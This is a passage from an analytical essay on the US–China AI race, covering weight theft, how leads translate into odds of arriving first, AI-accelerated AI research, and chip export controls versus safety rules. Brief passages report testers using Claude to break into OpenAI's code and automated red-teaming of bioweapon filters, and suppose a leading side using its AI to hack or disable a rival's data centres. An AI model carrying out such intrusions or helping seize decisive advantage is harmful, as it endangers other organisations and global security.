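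### What thieves are known to have taken

As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. None appears to have been publicly confirmed since.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4. Such a leak helps every competitor, so a company can lose its lead over domestic as well as foreign rivals.

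The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google, where, according to Thiergart, an engineer left with more than 500 documents. The documents concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and did not include a finished model. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said Ding had been setting up an AI company in China while still working at Google.

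The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

In two cases from 2026, people gained access to an AI company's model or code without stealing any weights. Contractors used Claude Mythos Preview without permission for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In September, security testers reached some of OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

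The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that states haven't stolen a frontier model. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A criminal might try to sell or publish stolen weights, but a government would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

Rivals may also have had little need to steal weights so far, because they could learn much by distillation. Anthropic expects that to change. Stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, so those defences could make theft more likely.

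### How theft changes the value of speed

The effect on a side's chance of arriving first depends on how likely a theft is and how much of the lead survives it. With a spread of six months, a six-month lead gives a side a 73% chance of arriving first, and a one-month lead gives it 54%. If there is a 30% chance of a theft that cuts the lead from six months to one, the side's chance falls to 67% (70% of 73% plus 30% of 54%).

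If racing extends the lead by three months, to nine, the preferred side has an 82% chance of reaching advanced AI first, provided nobody steals the model. With the chance of theft still at 30%, the overall chance is 73%, a gain of six points. If the side neglects security to go faster and the chance of theft rises to 50%, the overall chance is 68%, which wipes out almost all of the gain.

| Case | Lead if no theft (months) | Chance of theft | Chance of arriving first |
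|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 6 | 30% | 67% |
| Faster, with the same security | 9 | 30% | 73% |
| Faster, with weaker security | 9 | 50% | 68% |
| Slower, with stronger security | 5 | 10% | 68% |

In the last row, a side gives up a month of its lead to make theft less likely. It is as likely to arrive first as the side that raced with weak security, even though it arrives four months later. Giving up that month raises its chance of arriving first if doing so cuts the chance of theft from 30% to below about 15%.

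Weakening security does more harm when the spread is smaller. If σ is three months, the preferred side has a 79% chance of arriving first if it keeps its present pace and a 77% chance if it races with weaker security.

Nobody has measured the chance of theft, so these percentages are only illustrations. A 30% chance over a race lasting several years doesn't seem extreme, since the leading companies can't reliably keep out a determined state. There is even less evidence about how much racing raises the risk, though there is reason to expect some effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing means being willing to trade some safety for speed. They are writing about safety in general, but a company that neglects protection against theft also puts its own lead at risk.

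The measures that would stop a state also slow research the most. SL4 sacrifices much more convenience and productivity than the levels below it. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could secure its weights only by limiting access to a few dozen people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. Thiergart said that the strict separation of information common in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. IFP adds that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

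A side can avoid part of this trade-off by paying for security in advance. IFP argues that developing secure chips, software and buildings doesn't slow AI down, because companies can wait to use them until a model is worth protecting. That works only if somebody starts early enough, since a secure data centre can't be built quickly even with plenty of money.

### Whether speed can make theft less of a problem

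A faster side may be able to use its own AI to protect itself. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and have AI search them for signs of spying, including spying by its own staff. It has also built an automated system to test the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one to two days instead of weeks or months. Those filters don't protect a model's weights, but the result suggests that AI could help a company find weaknesses before an attacker does.

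If racing added three months to the lead and the better AI it produced cut the chance of theft from 30% to 20%, the side's chance of reaching advanced AI first would rise from 67% to 76%. American companies may have some advantage in security, because Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models.

But IFP expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve changes before installing them across large systems. Anthropic also says weights will get harder to protect, partly because models are improving faster than defences. A state attacker also has skilled people and doesn't depend on having the best AI. So a lead in AI helps a company defend itself only if the company takes the time to use its better models for defence.

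Stolen weights also go out of date. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's score on Epoch's index in under three months, so a Chinese company that stole GPT-5.5 on the day of its release would soon have had a Chinese alternative. A thief gains more from an unreleased model, and can keep part of that gain by using the stolen model to build its own next one. If the thief still has access to the leader's systems, it can also steal the leader's next model.

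Suppose stolen models become outdated quickly, so a theft leaves the leader three months ahead instead of one. At its present pace, the leader then has a 70% chance of reaching advanced AI first. Racing with weaker security raises that to 72%, while racing with the same security raises it to 76%. Even with this smaller loss from theft, weaker security removes four of the six percentage points that racing would otherwise add.

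A shorter race also gives thieves less time. If the monthly risk is constant and adds up to 30% over 36 months, it is 28% over 33 months. But the defenders also lose those three months, and they need the time more if strong security takes years to build.

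## Whether a lead grows once AI does AI research

Although copying and theft shorten a lead, the strongest argument for speed is that self-improvement could soon lengthen it. AI already does part of the work of building better AI. If better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating in what writers call an intelligence explosion. The side that gets there a few months early might advance so fast that its rival never catches up. Alexander is sceptical of this, but in Astral Codex Ten he gives the example of China being six months ahead when America goes to sleep and having fusion, nanotechnology and starships by morning.

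The argument has grown stronger since he wrote that. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration now visible at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

However, a widening gap in capability is different from a longer lead in months, and only the lead in months affects who arrives first.

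### How much of the research AI now does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by the company's research staff. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

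OpenAI estimated in its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

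Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff had done them, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. The share of work Claude led had been under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

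Having Claude rate Claude is an obvious weakness. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring speed. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining model scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies'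 models.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other developers, which suggests it thinks a rival could copy at least some of what it has learned.

### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

OpenAI's pretraining record shows a much sharper break. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code.

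Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. These figures show that pretraining progress sped up, but not how much of the speedup came from AI doing research.

gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with far more computing power than before. This fits the record, since pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

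Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). METR researchers said in December that broader capability indexes showed no break like the one in the loss figures (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The loss record is therefore weak evidence that AI research is speeding itself up, and METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence.

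Even the doubling at Anthropic may have another cause. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak to help much at the time. Anthropic's similar jump came in late 2025, so it could be the same change arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. It found faster progress on three of four measures, but not on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

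OpenAI's acceleration put it ahead for a while, but Anthropic then sped up and overtook it. A lead gained from a burst of speed can therefore disappear when a rival has the same burst a year later.

### When both sides follow the same path

Suppose two sides follow the same path of progress, one six months behind the other. As progress speeds up, the follower still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, but the gap in capability on any given day grows.

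Capability here means effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. If effective compute doubles every d months, a leader L months ahead has 2^(L/d) times as much as the follower.

| Time to double capability | Gap with a one-month lag | Gap with a three-month lag | Gap with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
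| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A side six months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, and one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. The faster doubling could make being ahead far more valuable, but it doesn't make the leader more likely to reach advanced AI first.

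The lead in months changes only if the two sides speed up by different amounts or at different points on the path to advanced AI. Suppose side A's AI becomes good enough today to speed up research, and A would need another 24 months to reach advanced AI at the old pace. Side B is six months behind, and the spread is four and a half months.

| Case | A arrives (month) | B arrives (month) | A's lead (months) | A's chance of arriving first |
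|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up nobody's research | 24 | 30 | 6 | 79% |
| Each side's pace doubles when its own AI is good enough | 12 | 18 | 6 | 79% |
| Both sides' pace doubles today, because A sells its AI to everyone | 12 | 15 | 3 | 66% |
| A's pace doubles today, but B's rises by only half six months later, because B has fewer chips | 12 | 22 | 10 | 90% |

If A sells the AI that speeds up its research, B's research speeds up at a lower level of capability than A's did. The gap in capability stays the same, but B covers that distance twice as fast, so A's lead in months shrinks. If A keeps the AI to itself, B has to wait until its own AI is good enough to speed up its research.

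If each side's research speeds up only when its own AI is good enough, a month gained earlier adds just one month to a side's lead. If A had reached today's position a month sooner, its lead would be seven months instead of six, and its chance of arriving first would rise by about three and a half percentage points, the same as if AI sped up nobody's research. If A sold its AI to everyone, a month's worth of extra progress by today would add only half a month to its lead.

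Self-improvement could still make the leader more likely to win by shortening the race, which leaves less room for luck. But if the spread fell from four and a half months to three, another month of lead would add about three percentage points to the leader's chance of winning, slightly less than it would at the wider spread.

### Limits from chips, experiments and harder ideas

How sharply progress accelerates depends on how much extra research each further gain requires. Cotra explains that AI has to speed up a laboratory's researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the laboratory's overall progress.

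Suppose better methods used to supply half of all progress and more training compute the other half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. Tripling that pace with the same number of chips therefore takes nine times as much labour.

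Cotra estimates that labour must speed up four to nine times when the acceleration begins, and perhaps ten times after several months, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) cited earlier estimates of around two and four times, and noted that both came with strong warnings. It also noted that agents may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised methods used at the frontier.

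Other evidence shows that the amount of work AI produces can overstate how much it helps. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI, but the researcher Thomas Kwa inferred from this only that each was more than twice as productive. METR also found that about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a standard coding test weren't good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.

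In the same model, methods would have to improve seven times as fast for overall progress to reach four times its original pace. That would take 49 times the original labour, even if ideas got no harder to find. AI might supply that much labour, but it would need chips that researchers also want for experiments.

The process speeds up or fades depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table shows how long the first three doublings of capability take if each one doubles the amount of AI labour and the first takes six months.

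| Research needed for each new doubling | If only labour matters | If labour and experiments matter equally and chips stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last | 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months | 6, 6.4 and 6.8 months |
| Twice as much as the last | 6, 6 and 6 months | 6, 8.5 and 12 months |
| Three times as much as the last | 6, 9 and 13.5 months | 6, 12.7 and 27 months |

Only one of these six cases is an explosion. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last and only labour matters, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many would fit into 24 months. After about 18 months, the leader has completed five doublings and a follower six months behind has completed two. About three months later, the leader has completed eight and the follower three. But if experiments matter as much as labour and nobody adds chips, the same 1.5-fold increase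 in required research makes each doubling take slightly longer than the last.

Companies keep adding chips, which makes continued acceleration more likely. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks compute may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Alexander's doubts also rested on compute, which he thought was often the scarce resource. Further acceleration over the next year therefore seems likely, but there is little evidence that it could continue through many doublings.

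Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a related argument by Brundage and Werner that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. They add that an AI able to find ever more efficient algorithms might escape this limit, unless those discoveries also become harder to make.

### How a lead in months could grow

Self-improvement makes the leader more likely to reach advanced AI first only if it gives the leader more resources or slows the rival down before either side gets there.

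Chips are the most plausible reason for a lead to grow. The United States may have about two and a half times as much compute as China. If both have equally good human researchers, the square-root model makes American progress in methods about 1.6 times as fast. Once AI does all the labour, chips run both the researchers and their experiments, so American progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If only better methods were still needed and the United States took six months to develop them, China would take 15 months at the 2.5-times ratio, compared with about nine and a half at the 1.6-times ratio. The American lead would therefore grow by nine months instead of three and a half.

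Copying would reduce that gain. The gain also comes from owning more chips, so hurrying adds to it only if an earlier lead brings in more of them. That could happen if the company with the best model earns more from customers and outbids its competitors for chips. If this added 5% to the lead every month, an extra month of lead gained two years before the finish would grow to more than three months by then, and racing early would help a lot.

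The record so far doesn't show leads growing like this. The American lead over China averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. A seven-month lead growing by 5% a month would reach almost 13 months in a year, but the best estimate now is about six. This is an imperfect test, because AI led very little research before 2026 and copying may have cancelled some of the growth, but it is still some evidence against the view that leads compound.

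The leader could also slow its rival. It could stop selling its best models, so the rival could not use them for research or copy their outputs. Or it could use those models to break into the rival's systems and disrupt its work. Both would lengthen the lead, though the first would cost the leader revenue.

Whether self-improvement affects who wins also depends on where the finish line is. If it is AI that can do AI research, most self-improvement happens after someone has already won. If it is superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner proposed, the whole process may happen before anyone wins, which would give differences in chips time to affect the result. The argument that self-improvement makes racing worthwhile therefore requires a finish line late enough for self-improvement to affect who wins.

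### Momentum and the value of being further ahead

Goldstein and Salib illustrate the value of a lead with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts at mile 9.5, against an opponent at mile zero, should probably run. If both start at mile zero and could agree to cancel the race, they should. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States and China have more reason to cooperate when they are close in the AI race, because each then has a serious chance of losing.

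Goldstein and Salib recognise that AI may differ from a footrace because the size of the lead could matter. AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring an extra 5% of the world's output, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. The second 5% improvement is then worth three times as much as the first. They say such contests have momentum, meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. They think AI fits this description if it eventually speeds up economic or military growth, whose gains can fund still better AI.

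In a contest where a lead tends to grow, a side should race harder the further ahead it already is. Sides that are level gain little from their first steps, and Goldstein and Salib add that a rival can cancel even that small gain by matching the investment.

This is compatible with the contest function, in which an extra month adds most when the sides are level, because that function measures the chance of being first, while momentum concerns how much a lead is worth. With a spread of four and a half months, going from level to six months ahead raises a side's chance of arriving first by 29 percentage points, and going from six months ahead to 12 raises it by only 14. The second six months could still add more to the value of winning.

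The footrace analogy fits the contest function better than momentum. The prize in a footrace depends only on who finishes first, so a little more speed helps most when the runners are side by side. Goldstein and Salib accept that if the runners can't cancel the race, they should run "like mad". Their case for holding back when the sides are level therefore requires either that an agreement is possible or that small leads matter little. Someone who thinks that no agreement is possible and that a narrow defeat would be a disaster can accept the analogy and still want to go faster.

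The claim that a rival will match the investment assumes a pass-through of one, which parity doesn't guarantee. The claim gets some support from Harris and Vickers, who found that competitors try harder as the gap between them narrows. But a rival short of chips may be unable to match every increase.

### How large a decisive gap would be

Momentum matters most if a lead can grow into a decisive strategic advantage. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, such an advantage might require a gap of 15 levels of capability instead of one.

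If AI takes six months to advance each level, a six-month lead puts the leader one level ahead, and a 15-level gap requires a lead of seven and a half years. For a six-month lead to create a 15-level gap, AI would have to advance one level about every 12 days. A month gained by racing would then add two and a half levels. The levels are invented, but the calculation shows that the case for an unbridgeable gap depends much more on the pace of self-improvement than on whether the leader gains another month or two.

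Even that large a lead in AI might not let one side dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view, based on work by Ding and Dafoe, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. These weapons have to be manufactured, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. Dominating a nuclear power would also require a way to stop it from retaliating.

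*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how superintelligence might do that, by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others it cites expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

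The leader also has limited time. If the rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader would have to build its new weapons, or disable the rival's AI programme, within six months of reaching a given level of AI, before the rival reaches that level too. Superintelligence could shorten the design work to days, but factories, tests and deployment would take longer. A six-month lead is therefore more likely to be decisive if the leader can act through software alone, for example by disabling the rival's data centres, than if it first has to build an arsenal.

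## What more speed buys a side that is already ahead

In November 2025, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that the safety rules then under discussion could not end America's lead over China. He estimated that they would raise the cost of training by at most 2% and cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

He started from the cost of testing to reach the 2%. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location,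 the demands he expected next.

Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If he is right and every doubling is worth the same amount of time, a 2% cost takes away 0.86% of that lead (log₁₀ 1.02), or three to six days. With a six-month lead and a spread of four and a half months, losing six days lowers a side's chance of arriving first by about 0.7 percentage points. With the longer lead Alexander had in mind, the loss is about a tenth of a point or less, because an extra month adds less to a side's chance when it is further ahead.

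### Chip sales on the same scale

Alexander thought people worried about China should care far more about chip sales. His figures come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which considered the B30A. Nvidia was reportedly designing this chip for China, with half the power of its best chip at about half the price. IFP estimated how much new compute each country would gain in 2026 under nine scenarios. The last column here applies Alexander's conversion to those estimates.

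| Scenario for 2026 | America's new compute relative to China's | Months lost compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 times | – |
| No sales, but smuggling continues | 11 to 12 times | 5 to 11 |
| Nvidia sells China about a quarter of its planned output | 3.3 to 4 times | 11 to 23 |
| Nvidia sells China nearly half of its planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 times | 13 to 30 |
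| All American chipmakers sell heavily to China | From 1.6 times to slightly less than China's | 15 to 37 |

A fall from about 30 times to about two is worth 14 to 28 months, compared with three to six days for the safety rules.

That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of chip controls, because the ratios cover only one year's new chips and both countries already have older ones. Suppose America starts with ten times China's compute and doubles its own stock in a year. If China adds a thirtieth as much as America adds, America ends the year with 15 times China's total. If China adds half as much, America ends with 3.3 times. The difference between those outcomes is worth eight to 16 months, still about 75 times as much as a 2% cost.

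### Whether tenfold compute is worth a year

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and the best current estimate is about six. Both figures are well short of the 12 months or more that Alexander's conversion predicts for a tenfold advantage.

One explanation is that America never had ten times as much usable compute. IFP put America's advantage in AI supercomputers at about fivefold in 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in. The world total is about 20 million, so the rest of the world has about six times as much as China, and America alone has less than six times as much.

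A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much its leading laboratories can use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, a lot of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories. A country could own many more chips than its rival without using many more for its best model.

The other explanation is that a compute advantage produces a shorter lead than Alexander thought, because methods spread and followers use chips more efficiently. If a fivefold to tenfold advantage produced the seven-month lead, a tenfold advantage produces a lead of seven to ten months. A 2% cost would then shorten the lead by two to three days, and the fall in the advantage from 30 times to two times would shorten it by eight to twelve months.

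But if Sullivan is right that China has about 40% as much effective compute as America, a six-month lead implies that a tenfold compute advantage would give a 15-month lead. That is within Alexander's range, so he could be right about how compute converts into lead time but wrong about the tenfold figure.

The comparison between safety rules and chip sales holds either way, because changing the conversion scales both effects by the same proportion. But Alexander's reassurance depends partly on America having a lead of a year or two. With a lead of only six months, losing one month lowers America's chance of arriving first by nearly four percentage points. A delay of a few months would then matter, although a few days would still be trivial.

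### When a small cost causes a long delay

Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, replied that safety rules would slow AI companies by far more than their share of the budget. He gives the example of Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but slows the business by much more than 2.5%. He thinks compliance slows AI companies in a similar way, and suspects it would put off some of the young researchers they want to hire.

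Krishnan is right that a share of the training budget is the wrong measure, because the delay from a slower pace grows over time. A 2% rise in training costs delays a company once, by a few days. Working 2% slower for two years delays it by about two weeks, which lowers the chance that a side six months ahead reaches advanced AI first by just under two percentage points. If the rules made all its work take 10% longer, that side would lose about two and a half months of its lead, and its chance would fall from 79% to 69%.

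Krishnan's evidence doesn't show that the friction would be close to 10%, though. Facebook's lawyers handle everything the company does, while the bills Alexander discusses mainly require the largest AI developers to publish safety policies, test for a few dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Krishnan himself notes that the laboratories already spend heavily on testing. One team can also test a finished model while another trains the next. Alexander's tenfold adjustment for complexity and delay already covers some of the friction, although it rests on informal conversations.

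If a rule made a company wait three months for permission to train or use a model, and its research stopped during that time, the rule would slow the company as much as any other three-month delay, however little the paperwork cost.

Krishnan also objects to Alexander's account of China's strategy. Alexander says China plans to spend about ten years catching up in chipmaking, accept a lag of one to two years in models, and win by using AI more widely in factories, drones and other applications. Krishnan doubts that China is content to follow. DeepSeek's founder believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often redirected large amounts of money once it decided that something mattered.

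A more determined China would make the race closer, so every month America lost would matter more. But Krishnan also thinks that no American breakthrough would stay secret for years, which weakens his case against safety rules. If China copies American advances, slowing American research leaves it less to copy. Suppose 60% of any American delay also delayed China (a pass-through of 0.6). Rules that delayed American research by about two and a half months would then shorten the lead by only about one month, and would lower America's chance of getting there first by about four percentage points, compared with ten if China were not delayed at all.

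Alexander agrees that some rules could do a lot of damage. He objects to Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires schools, hospitals and small businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Such a law could slow the spread of AI, but it would have little effect on which country first builds the most advanced model.

Safety rules could even lengthen the lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. IFP estimates that if smuggling continued, China would gain the equivalent of 443,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, including 276,000 through smuggling. Stopping about 3% of that smuggling would cut China's new compute by 2%, enough to offset the cost Alexander estimates for the rules.

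### Measures that move one side or both

General acceleration is an inefficient way to lengthen America's lead because some of the time saved passes through to rivals. If rivals gain 40% to 80% of the time America saves, adding three months to the lead means bringing advanced AI forward by five to 15 months. Slowing China by three months adds as much to the lead without bringing advanced AI forward.

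| Measure | Effect on America's arrival | Effect on China's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Faster American research | Earlier | Earlier, mainly through copying |
| Fewer chip sales to China | Little change, or slightly earlier if chips are scarce | Later |
| Less smuggling | Little change | Later |
| Better security | Slightly later | Later, if it prevents theft or copying |
| Hiring researchers from China | Earlier | Later |
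| Hiring between American companies | Little change | Little change |

Chip controls can help America directly when factories are already making as many chips as they can, because nobody else can buy a chip that has been sold to China. The controls also reduce American chipmakers' revenue. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that an advantage in compute is self-reinforcing, since more chips lead to better products, more revenue and more money for research. Chip sales to China would help Chinese AI companies start the same cycle.

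Action against smuggling looks cheap for what it might achieve. Alexander reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, had about $50 million a year for work on chips. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly offered up to $1 billion to hire one AI researcher, enough to fund that work for 20 years. By IFP's figures, ending smuggling would raise America's advantage in new compute from about 11 times to 31 times.

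For a company, hiring may be the better option. When researchers leave one American laboratory for another, they help the second and hurt the first, and both effects shift the odds between the two without changing the national lead. Chip controls don't help one American company against another. Security helps against both American and foreign rivals, since a company that keeps its methods private keeps them from everyone, although the strictest protections also slow its own work.

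### What chip controls have done so far

American policy has changed direction several times. The Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China in 2022, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

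The administration did not approve the B30A, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its older H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). BIS began considering such sales case by case in January 2026. The terms in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number that American customers receive. That cap will tighten if American customers switch from H200s to newer chips.

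Policy then became stricter. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Chinese companies had also been able to rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. On 19 November a new rule closed much of this larger gap by requiring suppliers to get a licence for chips that will give such customers access to more than a set amount of computing power.

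The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses to compare chips. By IFP's figures, that is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

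Under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule that would extend restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies remains on hold until 10 January 2027.

Smuggling has been extensive. In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If they were all H200s, that would be about 1.2 million chips. IFP's smuggling estimate is similar in size, at about a million H100s, but covers only 2026.

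Nanos and colleagues rely partly on private data and partly on public trade records. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they were AI systems. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

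The November rule is already disrupting business. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). But Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, and they believe re-exports from America are China's largest source of chips.

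Two estimates of China's compute give a rough upper limit on what better enforcement could achieve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about 14%, including rented and smuggled chips. If America could eliminate the whole difference, China would be left with a little over a third of its compute. If a tenfold difference in compute is worth seven to ten months, that loss would lengthen the American lead by three to four and a half months. Three extra months would raise America's chance of arriving first from 79% to 88%.

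So far the controls haven't made the lead grow, since it is about as long now as its average from 2023 to 2025. Without them it might well have shrunk, but nobody can check that. The delays that Z.ai and Moonshot now face are the clearest sign that a shortage of chips is slowing Chinese developers.

### Whether controls make China self-reliant

The main objection to chip controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market at home. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may be giving Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon such a market, which subsidies never could. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the two companies are set to dominate China's market for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators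 to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to take 90% of that market.

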